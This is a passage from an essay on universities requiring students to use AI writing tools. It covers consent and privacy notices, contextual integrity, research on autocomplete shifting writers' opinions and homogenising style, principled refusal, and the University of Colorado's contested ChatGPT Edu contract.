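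Stated this broadly, the argument would also mean that a patient who needs an operation can't consent to surgery, since all her options are unattractive too. Most people think she can. The difference is that illness harms the patient if she refuses, whereas the university itself decides to take marks from the student. OpenAI could reply, much as the Turnitin judge reasoned, that the pressure came from someone else, but the student is no freer to refuse just because the organisation that wants the agreement isn't the one that sets the penalty.

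If a student would be penalized for refusing to use an AI writing tool, the university can make her agreement count as consent by removing the penalty, which in practice means offering an equivalent alternative. Even a very clear notice would not be enough, because she would know exactly what she was agreeing to but still could not refuse it.

A student also has to be able to withdraw her consent. Deleting her chats in week six won't remove her essay from a model that OpenAI has already trained on it. A notice with instructions to turn off training before she pastes anything in can reduce the damage. If the course uses ChatGPT until week twelve, she will lose marks for closing her account, and only the instructor can let her stop halfway through without losing them.

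### What the learning analytics debate adds

Before chatbots, universities had a similar argument about learning analytics, the practice of tracking students through course software to improve teaching or predict who is likely to fail. Slade and Prinsloo (2013), in *Learning Analytics*, proposed six principles for it. They wanted universities to treat students as agents who help decide what data to collect, to be open about who sees it, and to give it an expiry date so that a bad first year doesn't count against a student for her whole degree. But their last principle was that universities must use the data.

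These principles conflict when a student refuses consent. Slade and Prinsloo would let a university use her data in anonymised reports to regulators and funders anyway, because they think the benefit to the majority outweighs her objection. They would let her opt out of personalised support as long as she understood the consequences. They also suggest that universities regularly ask students to renew their consent, since the uses of data change.

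The case for overruling a student who refuses to use a chatbot is much weaker than the case for including her data in a report on dropout rates against her wishes. The report becomes less accurate if some students are missing from it, so one student's refusal disadvantages the others. If one student revises her essay without ChatGPT, her classmates can still get the same comments from it. Her refusal may make more work for the instructor, but that hardly justifies overruling her.

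Rubel and Jones add that privacy is always about particular information and a particular person who might see it. They imagine a student who watches all the online lectures the day before an exam. The university might have a good reason to study such habits across thousands of students, but an instructor who saw hers might grade her more harshly. Likewise, even if Dana Reyes had agreed to let the IT office count her 412 messages, that would not have meant she agreed to let her instructor see the total.

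#### Jones's consent model

Jones wanted to give students real control over such data while accepting that a university needs some of it. His model has four steps.

1. **Identify the student.** Universities already know who students are when they log in. Jones would use the login to link data to the student it describes, so that her choices can apply to it wherever it goes.
2. **Compare her preferences with each request.** Software checks what a system or member of staff wants against what she has allowed. She might let instructors see her activity on the course website but not her IP address, in which case the software would release the activity and withhold the address.
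3. **Give her a dashboard.** A single page explains who uses her data and why, with short summaries modelled on nutrition labels, and lets her switch particular uses on or off.
4. **Justify the defaults.** The university may choose the starting settings and may lock some of them, but it has to tell students why.

Jones based the second step on the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a web standard from the early 2000s. Websites published their privacy policies in a form browsers could read, and the browser warned users if a policy conflicted with their settings. P3P worked technically but failed in practice because adoption was voluntary, companies had little reason to respect users' preferences, and Google and others found ways around them. A university has a better chance of making such a system work, because it can refuse to buy from companies that don't comply.

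In Norway, students can connect to outside services through a national login system. If a student opts out, the system sends the service an instruction to delete her identifiable data. However, a university may require students to consent to certain services, and then their agreement is no longer voluntary.

Much of the model would also work for an institutional account or a gateway, since both use the university's login, but it would be of little use for consumer accounts. A dashboard could let students decide whether the IT office sees their message counts by name, or whether the university deletes their chats at the end of term.

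Jones's model also works better for metadata than for writing. Software can withhold a student's IP address from a chatbot, but the chatbot can't comment usefully on an essay about the bakery fire without reading about the fire. Jones cites research showing that people disclose more when they feel in control, so a page of privacy settings might make a student careless about what she pastes in. He described the model as conceptual and its effectiveness as unknown.

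The last step, telling the class why the course needs a compulsory chatbot, may be the most useful for instructors. If an instructor can't think of a reason that would satisfy a sceptical student, she probably shouldn't require the chatbot.

### Accepting surveillance in order to pass

Randtke and Reagan (2026), of Georgia Southern University, go further and object to requiring AI tools at all. In a conference poster, *Cyberethics, Data Surveillance, and the Classroom*, they argue that only a few very large companies can afford to train AI models, which creates the conditions for a natural monopoly. Universities used to run much of their teaching software themselves or buy it from small firms. Now students' behavioural data goes to companies whose main business, in their view, is surveillance. When an instructor requires such a tool, students have to accept that surveillance, and give up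 some intellectual freedom, to finish the course.

The point about consent is sound, and it would hold however many AI companies there were to choose from. The claim about monopoly is weaker, since the Fontys gateway in the Netherlands offered students several open models as well as those of the big American companies. "Surveillance" is a fair word for a free account that shows ads and allows training on users' data by default, but it fits an institutional account less well if the contract rules out both. Randtke and Reagan recommend that librarians teach students about privacy, which would inform students but would not give them any more freedom to refuse.

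#### Three replies

Agreeing to do coursework is not the same as agreeing to give a particular company an essay about one's family. Students' agreement to course requirements when they enrol is a good defence of requirements in general, including exams, for which nobody asks their consent. The defence is stronger at Purdue, where new students can know in advance that they will have to study AI. But Cormack (2016), in *A Data Protection Framework for Learning Analytics*, pointed out that consent given at the start of a course gives students no meaningful control over their data three or more years later. The enrolment argument works best for an elective whose description names the tool before students register.

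A second reply is that students already use software they did not choose, and if Canvas doesn't need their consent, neither should ChatGPT. But the older practice may be wrong too. The MIT Press Reader's *Privacy and Paternalism* criticises schools for leaving students and parents with no practical way to avoid companies whose data practices put students' privacy at risk. A chatbot also often receives more than Canvas does. Canvas gets the finished essay, while ChatGPT may also get a student's false starts and the questions they were too embarrassed to ask their instructor. The comparison is still fair in one respect, because where Canvas is acceptable, the reason is that the university controls what the company does with the data rather than that students clicked a button.

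The most persuasive reply is that contracts and law may protect students better than individual choice can. A student cannot negotiate with OpenAI, but a university can forbid training on everyone's chats, including those of students who would never have found the setting. Jones, Rubel and LeClere, in *A matter of trust*, describe universities as information fiduciaries, meaning they owe students a duty of care and loyalty in handling their data, much as doctors do to patients. Prinsloo and Slade (2016), in *Student Vulnerability, Agency and Learning Analytics*, also stress the university's fiduciary duty and its power over students. Cormack adds that relying on consent may exclude the students who would benefit most from early help.

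This reply shows that the university may not need the student's consent, not that she gave it. A university that relies on it should therefore stop calling the click consent, and it needs another way to decide which uses are acceptable. Rubel and Jones suggest that a university should not collect information about behaviour it has no legitimate reason to influence. Under that rule, it could look at how students revise their drafts, but not at what they ask a chatbot about religion or politics. They also warn that what benefits a university does not always benefit its students, which is a reason not to leave every decision to the people who negotiate the contract.

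### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's alternative to consent is contextual integrity, which she set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On this view, people expect information to be shared in certain ways in each setting, and sharing it in ways that don't suit the setting violates their privacy. A patient who tells her doctor about a rash expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not her employer.

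Describing a flow of information means saying who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. If a new technology changes any of these in a way that goes against established expectations, there is a presumption that something has gone wrong. The change may still be justified, depending on the purposes of the setting (a writing course, in the case of the family essay) and other values such as fairness and autonomy.

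| Who receives the essay | On what terms | Does it fit a writing course? |
|---|---|---|
| The instructor | To comment on it and grade it | Yes, students expect this |
| A tutor at the campus writing centre | To comment on it | Yes |
| OpenAI, through an institutional account | To generate comments, with no training, but the university may be able to retrieve the chat | Partly, since the purpose fits but few students expect the university's access |
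| OpenAI, through a free account | To generate comments, train models unless she opts out, and choose ads | No, since training and ads have nothing to do with the course |

Under this approach, a flow of information can be wrong even if the student clicked "I agree", and acceptable even if nobody asked her. The approach also covers her father, who is the subject of the essay but never sees a sign-up page. Consent theories largely leave him out unless someone asks for his agreement too.

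One difficulty is that expectations change. If most writing courses use chatbots in five years, students will expect OpenAI to receive their essays, and the presumption against it will disappear because the practice became common. The question about purposes and values guards against this to some extent, but instructors and students may answer it differently, and the theory does not specify whose answer should prevail. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critical essay, concedes that contextual integrity may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. American state privacy laws still rely mostly on notice and choice.

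Contextual integrity is most useful to an instructor before the course starts, when she is choosing the tool and the type of account. It can give her a reason not to require free accounts for the family essay, however good the notice is. Students still need a notice about the tool and account she chooses.

### What universities tell students

The University of Texas at Austin's *Requiring Generative AI in the Classroom* recommends that instructors who want to require a generative AI tool list it under required course materials in the syllabus, review the university's acceptable use policy with the class, and teach students how to stop the company from training on their data. Instructors with questions about a tool should tell the security office how the class will use it, whether it runs in the cloud and whether it will handle confidential university data. Instructors also have to register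 the tool, even if it is free, with the University Co-op, which keeps the list of course materials.

The advice about training settings is good, and a student who reads the syllabus in the first week may still have time to switch courses. But the recommendations do not mention an alternative to the chatbot or say what to do if a student objects. In effect, the university treats the chatbot like a textbook that students need to know about before they buy it.

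Carnegie Mellon University's *ChatGPT EDU End User License Agreement (EULA)* (2025) begins, "By accessing or using ChatGPT EDU, you agree to comply". If an instructor requires ChatGPT Edu for homework, a student therefore accepts the agreement when she uses it to do that homework.

The agreement is more precise about the student's duties than about the university's. She may use ChatGPT only for academic purposes and must turn off chat sharing between groups unless someone has authorised it. The university reserves the right to monitor usage but does not explain who would do so or whether they would read her chats. The agreement also gives no retention period and no way to decline.

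The agreement's rules on content could also confuse the student. Users may not enter health data protected by HIPAA, the American medical privacy law. HIPAA mainly binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it would not normally cover a daughter's own account of her mother's illness. Few first-year students would know that, and a cautious one might conclude that the agreement forbids the essay her instructor assigned.

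Carnegie Mellon expects faculty who sponsor student subscriptions to tell students about the terms. Leaving this to instructors is risky. Quality Matters, a set of standards for online courses, requires instructors to link to the privacy policy of every outside tool. Jones looked at more than 7,000 syllabi for online courses in library and information science and found the standard applied only once. Not all of those instructors had to follow it, but privacy is a professional concern in their field.

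#### The guidelines of 43 universities

Universities' general AI guidelines tend to make individuals responsible for protecting privacy. *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed the guidelines of 43 universities in 12 countries, collected between June and December 2024. Thirty of the universities discussed personal or sensitive information. Many told students and staff not to enter it, and expected them to choose a safe tool from the many available without detailed assessments to guide them. UCLA made users responsible for learning about the tools' limitations and risks, and the Tokyo Institute of Technology asked students to use "good sense and judgment".

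IT departments were more specific about approved tools and risk assessments, but 16 of the 19 whose guidance the researchers examined simply referred people to existing data protection policies. Universities that had bought licences mainly presented them as protection against AI being trained on student data.

Two universities came closer to addressing required use. The London School of Economics asked instructors to consider letting students with concerns about a tool's cost, privacy or security opt out of using it. The University of California, Berkeley warned that people who accept click-through agreements without authority to sign may be personally responsible for complying with the terms. That warning seems to be for staff who might commit the university to a contract, but it makes it odd for an instructor at any university to tell a first-year student to accept similar terms on her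 own behalf.

Ng and colleagues studied mostly highly ranked research universities that publish guidelines in English, and some of those guidelines will have changed since 2024. They also examined what universities publish, not what instructors do. But it is reasonable to hold people responsible for their choice of tool only if they have a choice, and students don't have one when a course requires them to use the tool.

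### What students know and fear

Surveys differ widely on how much students worry about their data. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026) found that 57% of the humanities and social science students surveyed were satisfied with AI tools' privacy, 37% were neutral and 6% were dissatisfied. In *Integrating Generative AI-enhanced Cognitive Systems in Higher Education* (2026), 46% of about 60 students were concerned about privacy and data ownership, though more of them worried about the quality of the answers. *A Systematic AI Adoption Framework for Higher Education* (2026) reports that 12 of 151 students mentioned data privacy as a concern. About 85% of the AI users in that survey used only free versions.

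The samples differ too much for a direct comparison, and two of them are small. Part of the gap probably comes from the questions, since a student may worry about privacy only when a researcher asks about it. The large neutral group in the Chinese survey could include many students who don't know what the companies do with their chats. *Platforms, Perceptions, and Privacy* (2023) suggests that students tend to think of educational technology as tools, not as platforms, and that this view may be hard to change by the time they reach university. A student who thinks of ChatGPT as a tool like a calculator has no reason to ask who else sees what they type.

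In *Towards More Transparency in Learning Analytics*, Sepp (2025) tested whether a better notice helps by showing each of 187 Australian students one of three notices from an invented university: a vague paragraph, a detailed text, or a label with icons like those in app stores. The students rated how sure they were that the university collected each of 18 kinds of data, from 1 (sure it didn't) to 5 (sure it did). The average was 3.34 after the vague notice, 4.05 after the detailed text and 3.91 after the label. The difference between the text and the label was not statistically significant, so an instructor can write a few plain sentences without icons.

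The detailed notices did not make students more or less willing to accept the data collection. This is mildly reassuring for instructors who fear that an honest notice will provoke opposition, but most students still wanted the choice to opt in or out.

Students in all three groups thought that private companies did not and should not have access to their data. Sepp notes that the companies behind course software and AI tools do have access. None of the three notices mentioned this, so the experiment can't show whether naming the companies would have corrected the mistake. Most of the students came from one regional university and answered right after reading the notice, when it is easiest to remember.

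### A model notice

The following notice is for a revision exercise on ChatGPT Edu at an invented university. An instructor would have to get the real details from her own university, where they may not be written down.

> **Using ChatGPT for comments on essay 2**
>
> In week 4 you will paste your draft into ChatGPT Edu and ask for comments, so that you can practise judging which ones to ignore. This step is required and counts for 5% of your grade. OpenAI, an American company, receives everything you type or upload, along with your name, university email address and technical data about your visit. It checks chats for misuse but does not train its models on them. I cannot open your chats, but university lawyers and security staff can obtain them for a legal or security investigation. The IT office can see how many messages you send, but does not tell instructors. The university deletes chats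 after 180 days and keeps no other copy. If you delete a chat sooner, OpenAI removes it within 30 days unless it must keep it for legal or security reasons. You need to delete uploaded files separately. If your draft contains private details about other people, you may change names and places before you paste it in. If any of this changes, I will tell you before you next have to use ChatGPT. You can send questions or objections to Dr Lee, who does not grade this course, by 29 January.

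The notice has no "I agree" button. The instructor can ask students to confirm that they have read it, but if she asked them to confirm that they consent, some would have to lie to get their 5%. The notice also covers only this exercise, so if she later wanted to use the chats for research, she would have to ask separately.

Students can send objections to Dr Lee's address, but they have no right to do the exercise another way. Changing names and places, as students are advised to do, would do little to disguise the people in the essay about the bakery fire. The student's father still has no say in whether OpenAI receives information about him. The notice also does not help a student who wants to learn to revise without a chatbot.

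## Weighing the effect on students' opinions, style and freedom to explore ideas

A student can learn from a privacy notice where her draft will go, but not how the chatbot will change it. Even a chatbot that stored nothing could suggest an argument she would never have made, or replace a phrase that only her family uses with a more common one.

People who worry about these effects usually claim that AI suggestions shift writers' opinions, that they make everyone's writing alike, or that students avoid sensitive ideas when someone may read their chats. The evidence for these claims is very uneven.

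### Shifting opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw grey text that continued their sentences whenever they paused, and they could accept it or keep typing. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed the model to argue to one group of them that social media is good and to the other group that it is bad.

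Participants who wrote with a model were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue the model's side. Their opinions shifted less than their writing did. In a survey soon afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable model said social media was good for society, against 35% of unaided writers. The critical model had a similar effect in the other direction. Each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions. The researchers asked participants about their prior opinions only after the writing task, when the model might already have influenced their answers.

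Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues addressed that problem in later work with 2,582 people, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In their first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing, some with autocomplete suggestions that favoured it. Those who had these suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing and moved less, so the arguments alone can't explain the effect.

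In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Participants who saw the model's biased suggestions shifted towards the position those suggestions favoured, while those who wrote alone did not.

The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, as Naaman told Scientific American. About three quarters of participants with AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A warning in the syllabus probably wouldn't stop biased autocomplete from influencing students' opinions.

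To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Suggestions often arrived before people had decided what to say, so people judged the model's idea instead of looking for their own. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. Another had planned to stress the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". When writers saw suggestions on a topic, they wrote more about it, even in the words they typed themselves. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

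This is close to what the student with the family essay feared, and it could happen without any political bias in the model.

The finding that opinions shifted is harder to apply to a classroom, because the researchers made their models take sides. An instructor who assigns ChatGPT doesn't do this, and an ordinary chatbot might push different students in different directions. Persuasion is also a normal and valuable part of education. But students know that their instructor has opinions and can argue with them, while most people in these experiments didn't notice that the model was taking a side.

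Nobody has measured how long the effect of biased autocomplete lasts. The closest evidence comes from conversations in which an AI tried to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people after five to ten months and found that about 14% of the AI's effect remained. If the autocomplete effect faded as much, a half-point shift would shrink to about 0.07 points. However, a student who had to use the tool every week would see new suggestions before the effect of the old ones had worn off.

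### Writing alike

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) provide the clearest evidence of writing becoming more alike in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some wrote without help, and others had autocomplete that the researchers had not steered towards either culture.

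The first food the AI tool suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. One Indian participant who wrote without the tool described making biryani in the Malabar style and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, who wrote with its suggestions, praised the "rich flavors and spices" of biryani.

Indian and American essays on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale from −1 to 1. Indian writers moved towards American style more than the reverse, and corrected grammar did not account for the change. The accuracy of a simple program trained to guess each writer's country fell from 90.6% for essays written alone to 83.5% for those written with AI. For the emails, which had no mentions of food or festivals to reveal the writer's country, it fell from 82.9% to 60%, not much better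 than guessing.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to AI did not make students' essays more alike. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, with AI allowed in some sessions, chosen at random, and forbidden in the others. About 70% of the students who could use AI did so. The share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated was 22 percentage points higher for students who could use AI than for the others. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, this difference had disappeared.

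Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. The students worked from a shared reading on a technical subject, carbon capture, and more of them asked the chatbot to explain concepts (56%) than to draft text (29%). When someone writes about a favourite festival and suggestions appear mid-sentence, the model has many more chances to replace something personal. The family essay is much more like the festival essay than the carbon capture task.

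Ordinary coursework has changed too. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models*, Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) examined 1,619 reports that Carnegie Mellon students wrote for an introductory statistics course between 2021 and 2025. The style moved towards that of AI text, most of all in introductions and conclusions. The verb "underscore" never appeared in the 2021 and 2022 reports but appeared 35 times in those from 2024 and 2025.

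The reports also became more like the writing of published statisticians, which is partly the aim of the course, but this seems to be mainly because the students picked up AI habits. Colando and colleagues did not know which students had used AI. They also compared the reports with AI text and expert writing but not with one another, and a class's writing can become more like AI text while still varying from student to student.

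How much a model makes students' essays alike depends on what they ask it to do. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) ran 1,375 student essays through a model with three different instructions and had a second model score the results. Under all three instructions, the essays became much more uniform in how well their paragraphs connected, with the variance falling by 68% to 78%. The range of viewpoints did not narrow, and under two of the instructions it varied more from essay to essay.

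Depth of argument became more uniform when the researchers just asked the model to improve the essay, but more varied when they asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs. No student took part in the rewriting, so these figures correspond to a student accepting all of the model's changes.

Little is lost if students' paragraphs become alike in being well connected, since writing courses try to teach everyone to write that way. Sameness matters for autonomy when it is a sign that the tool has made choices the student would rather have made herself. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, came closest to testing this. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions and then edit an AI version of each until it reflected their opinion. Readers who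 didn't know which version they were reading rated the AI versions as more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI versions, readers also saw less difference between writers on 22 of 29 measures, such as how confident each writer seemed.

Most of the writers said they did not want AI to make them sound more extreme, yet they edited the AI text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, a warning about these effects changed neither habit. Even if the participants knowingly accepted a little distortion in return for clearer prose, that was their choice to make, because they could always choose their own paragraph instead. A student who has to hand in the AI-revised version doesn't have that choice.

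The distortion was smaller when the model worked from the writer's own paragraph. On measures scored out of 100, readers' ratings shifted by an average of about 5 or 6 points, compared with 10.5 when the model had only a number showing how much the writer agreed. An instructor who requires a chatbot can therefore reduce the effect by having students write a full draft first.

### How close these studies come to required use

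| Study | Model | Did people have to use it? | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | GPT-3 | Suggestions appeared unasked, but accepting them was optional | Not tested |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, as told by Dolan | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | The same | Not tested |
| Agarwal and colleagues | GPT-4o | The same | Not tested |
| Röttger and colleagues | Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT | They had to edit an AI paragraph, but could reject it afterwards | Does not apply, as the study measured readers' impressions |
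| Contractor and Reyes | GPT-4o, or any other tool | No, it was only allowed | AI traces had gone after a week |
| Colando and colleagues | Unknown | No | Unknown, as each term had different students |
| Inoshita and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | No student used it | Does not apply |

The autocomplete experiments resemble the use of writing features that are on by default. Their most important result for universities may be the shift among people who accepted none of the suggestions, because it suggests that the writing help in a student's word processor can influence her even if she ignores it. That is a good reason for administrators to leave such features off until a student turns them on.

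None of these studies made a grade depend on using AI. A student who has to show that she engaged with a chatbot's suggestions might accept more of them to please her instructor. If the assignment asked her to criticise them, she might accept fewer than she would at home. The models in the opinion experiments are also several years old. Current models write far better, which could make their suggestions more persuasive, but those suggestions may be closer to what an individual writer is trying to say.

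### Fear of being read

The third claim is about the record a tool keeps, so it concerns privacy as well as autonomy. Neil Richards, an American legal scholar, uses the term intellectual privacy for protection from surveillance or interference while people form ideas by thinking, reading or talking to someone they trust. He argues that people who feel watched avoid new, controversial or deviant ideas, and that watching also gives the watcher power over them. He told Selinger in the interview *What is intellectual privacy, and how yours is being violated* that records of reading, thinking and communication should have special legal protection.

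A chat with an AI tool about an unfinished essay can record thoughts that a student might otherwise keep private. For example, a student writing about drug policy might want to ask for the best case for legalising heroin, and then whether her brother's addiction counts against it. In a seminar, she can choose whether to raise either question. If she has to use a university account to explore them with the tool, the university that awards her degree may be able to retrieve both.

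There is little evidence on whether students hold back when they think they are monitored. The California State students who avoided ChatGPT Edu for fear of monitoring chose a different account, but that doesn't show whether they stopped asking certain questions. The experiments on opinion and style don't help, because they did not vary who people believed would read their text.

A university could test the claim by telling a random half of a class that it can retrieve their chats, then comparing what the two halves ask about. Someone would have to read the chats or have software sort them by topic, so the researchers would need the students' permission to do some of the monitoring they were studying.

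Some students ask a chatbot questions they would be embarrassed to ask an instructor, so even a monitored chatbot could leave them freer to explore ideas than office hours do.

The fear of being read also complicates honest notices, because a student who learns that university lawyers can obtain her chats is better informed but has a new reason to censor herself. Sepp's experiment with notices can't show whether this happens, because it asked students what they would accept, not what they would type. Letting fewer people read the chats would help students more than making the notice vaguer. Until someone has tested whether students censor themselves, instructors would be wise not to require a chatbot for essays on sensitive subjects.

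### What students gain from the same tools

For some students, a chatbot makes it easier to say what they mean. The Indian participants in the autocomplete experiment took 35% less time on each task with suggestions (about 180 seconds, compared with 278 without). In the British experiment, the odds that readers would take a writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high when AI had helped. This distorts readers' impression of the writer, but a student who loses marks for unidiomatic English might welcome it.

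Inoshita and colleagues review two trials that address this more directly. In one, with 150 Chinese university students, those who used ChatGPT got higher writing scores than those who used an older feedback program or neither tool. In the other, with 259 university students, AI feedback helped particularly with organisation and content. The first trial also showed signs of a drawback, because students in the ChatGPT group came to have a weaker image of the second-language writers they hoped to become, even as their scores rose.

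None of these studies was designed to test the effects on disabled students, so the case here rests more on argument. A student who can type only a few words at a time could have a chatbot turn her notes into sentences and then correct them, and a student with dyslexia could check that a paragraph says what she intended. A rule that everyone must draft by hand could restrict these students' autonomy more than a chatbot would. But a required tool can also exclude people, for instance if it works badly with a screen reader. Several writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed found that inline suggestions broke their train of thought, which could be a serious obstacle for a student who already struggles to concentrate.

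These benefits are a strong argument against banning AI and for letting students choose to use it, but they don't show that a student who gains nothing from it should have to use it.

A better argument for a requirement is that people control a tool only once they have learned to direct it. The experiment with different instructions supports this, since a precise request left more variety in the arguments than a vague one. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the initial idea is his, and students could practise this in class. How students use AI may also affect what they learn. In the study by Contractor and Reyes, students who used it as a tutor still scored better than the control group a week later, while those who had it write for them did not, though the students chose how to use it.

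Experience with AI also seems to improve students' judgement of how much it helps. In that study, students who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their test scores by 25.5 percentage points, while those who had been allowed to use it estimated 3.0, close to the true effect of 3.9. Someone who has never tried a chatbot may therefore refuse or want one because of a mistaken idea of what it can do.

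This supports a short, well-designed exercise more than a term of compulsory drafting with AI. But the people who were warned about biased autocomplete still moved towards the opinion in its suggestions, so skill in giving instructions may not protect a student from influence she can't see.

### Refusing on principle

Some students would refuse to use AI writing tools even if every study found that the tools improved their prose and did not change their opinions, because they object to taking part in something they think is wrong.

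- **Labour:** A student may believe that AI companies exploit the people whose work goes into their models. Agarwal and colleagues cite criticism that companies take data from low-paid workers outside the West to build models that serve those regions badly. Others object that companies have trained models on writers' work without asking.
- **Environment:** A student who tries to limit her use of energy and water may not want to add to the demand from data centres for help she doesn't need.
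- **Authorship:** A student may think it dishonest to put her name to sentences she did not write. Many universities have taught her to think so. The Carnegie Mellon statistics course told students that "the work and words you submit must be your own".

These claims are about autonomy because they concern a student's freedom to act on her own values. Neither better contract terms nor evidence that the tool is good for her would answer them.

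A student can object to using a chatbot because she wants no part in the practice, even if her own prompts make no difference to the climate or to anyone's wages. Someone who refuses to eat meat doesn't usually think she is saving a particular cow, but she has the same reason for refusing.

The charge of inconsistency is harder to answer. The student already uses a laptop and streams films, and both depend on factories or data centres she might also object to. She could reply that she avoids what she can, and that people may hold principles without applying them perfectly. Still, a university can't excuse students from everything they disapprove of, so it needs some way to decide which objections to accommodate.

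A good test of whether students should be allowed to refuse an AI tool is how closely the tool is tied to what the course teaches. A student who enrols in a course on applying AI in finance can hardly expect to pass without using AI. In a first-year writing course, a chatbot is only one of several ways to learn revision, so the university loses little by letting a student refuse it, as some universities already do. With this test, nobody has to judge whether a student's objection is sincere, which an instructor is badly placed to do.

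It still helps to ask a student what she objects to, as long as she doesn't have to defend her objection, because her answer affects which alternatives she could accept. A student who thinks she should write her own sentences may be happy to get questions about them from a chatbot, but one who objects to how the company built the model won't want to use it for that either.

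## Setting privacy terms in the university's contract

No contract will satisfy a student who refuses to use AI on principle. But the student who wrote an essay about her family also cares where it goes, and a good contract can protect it better than any choice she makes on a sign-up page.

When a student clicks "I agree", she accepts terms that the company wrote and can later change. A university can negotiate the terms, hold the company to them until the contract ends, check that the company complies and claim damages if it doesn't. The university's contract can also override any terms students click to accept. In its January 2025 agreement with California State University, OpenAI accepted that all click-through terms would be "null and void".

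The contract protects only institutional accounts. Students usually can't enforce it because only the university and the company have signed it, so a student may have no remedy if the company breaks a term and the university overlooks it. A university can reduce this problem by publishing the main terms as its own promise to students, or by stating in the contract that students may enforce them.

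### The University of Colorado's agreement with OpenAI

The University of Colorado (CU) signed a three-year agreement for ChatGPT Edu in January 2026, renewable each year, and announced it in February. The first year cost about $2 million for more than 100,000 students and staff on four campuses. Government Technology's *CU Boulder Community Raises Concerns Over ChatGPT Edu Deal* reported that the agreement barred OpenAI from training its public models on CU's data, and that CU would own identifiable student data and could audit a person's use of ChatGPT in "isolated and limited cases".

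Aaron Gluck, a PhD student who studies machine learning in education, helped write a letter of dissent that had more than 700 signatures by 31 March. He worried that OpenAI could still use de-identified data for research or to improve its products. Critics also pointed out that the agreement did not name the employees who could see identifiable data or conduct audits. The working group behind the deal included the university system's chief information officer and chief procurement officer, but according to the letter it lacked students, faculty and people with deep AI expertise. The signatories wanted explicit limits on data use, and audits that students and faculty could verify.

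The Boulder campus's provost had replied to early criticism on 3 March in *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* (Stevens, 2026). She acknowledged concerns that the university had not broadly consulted faculty, staff and students before finalising the contract. She argued that the contract reduced risk, because more than 28,000 people on campus had already registered ChatGPT accounts with university addresses, often without the contract's protections. Chats on the new accounts would be private by default, and OpenAI would have to tell the university about any legal request for its data unless the law forbade disclosure.

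This is a good reason to have a contract, but it doesn't show that these terms were good enough. Stevens did not mention de-identified data or say who could carry out an audit. According to CPR News' *CU faculty, staff and students push back against university-controlled AI rollout* (2026), she also didn't say whether the university would tell students if the police asked for their chats.

#### What the critics achieved

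CU and OpenAI amended the section on student data on 19 March. At the request of the system's Faculty Council, the university also delayed student access until at least 14 August, according to Axios' *CU delays ChatGPT access for students* (2026). Staff got access on 31 March as planned. Two days later, the Boulder Faculty Assembly voted to set aside its *Resolution to Postpone Deployment of ChatGPT Edu* (2026), which called for the whole campus, including staff, to wait until after the short May term. The resolution also asked the university to keep instructors from sharing student work with ChatGPT Edu until, among other things, the contract's problems had been fixed.

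The Boulder Faculty Assembly discussed the amended contract with OpenAI on 16 April. According to its *BFA Special Assembly Meeting Minutes* (2026), Faith Boninger, who studies contracts between schools and technology companies, said the original version had let OpenAI own de-identified student data and use it commercially. She thought the amendment allowed much the same in more opaque language. It set no clear limit on how long OpenAI keeps student data and let OpenAI share the data with subcontractors that could change.

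Boninger also doubted that OpenAI could count as a school official under FERPA, because CU can't see the company's internal policies and so can't control it. FERPA requires the university to control the student records, not the whole company, but her objection is strong if the university has no right to inspect what happens to those records.

Jed Brown, a computer scientist, objected that the amended contract made CU the owner of what students write, contrary to university policy, and required CU to indemnify OpenAI, which means promising to cover OpenAI's losses if someone else sues it.

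Jeremiah Contreras of the business school disagreed with those at the meeting who opposed the deal. He thought staying out was riskier because students were already using models with no data protection. In a survey before the meeting, 82% of the faculty who responded had a major issue with the contract, but only 49% thought it was against the university's interest. Faculty with complaints were probably more likely to respond.

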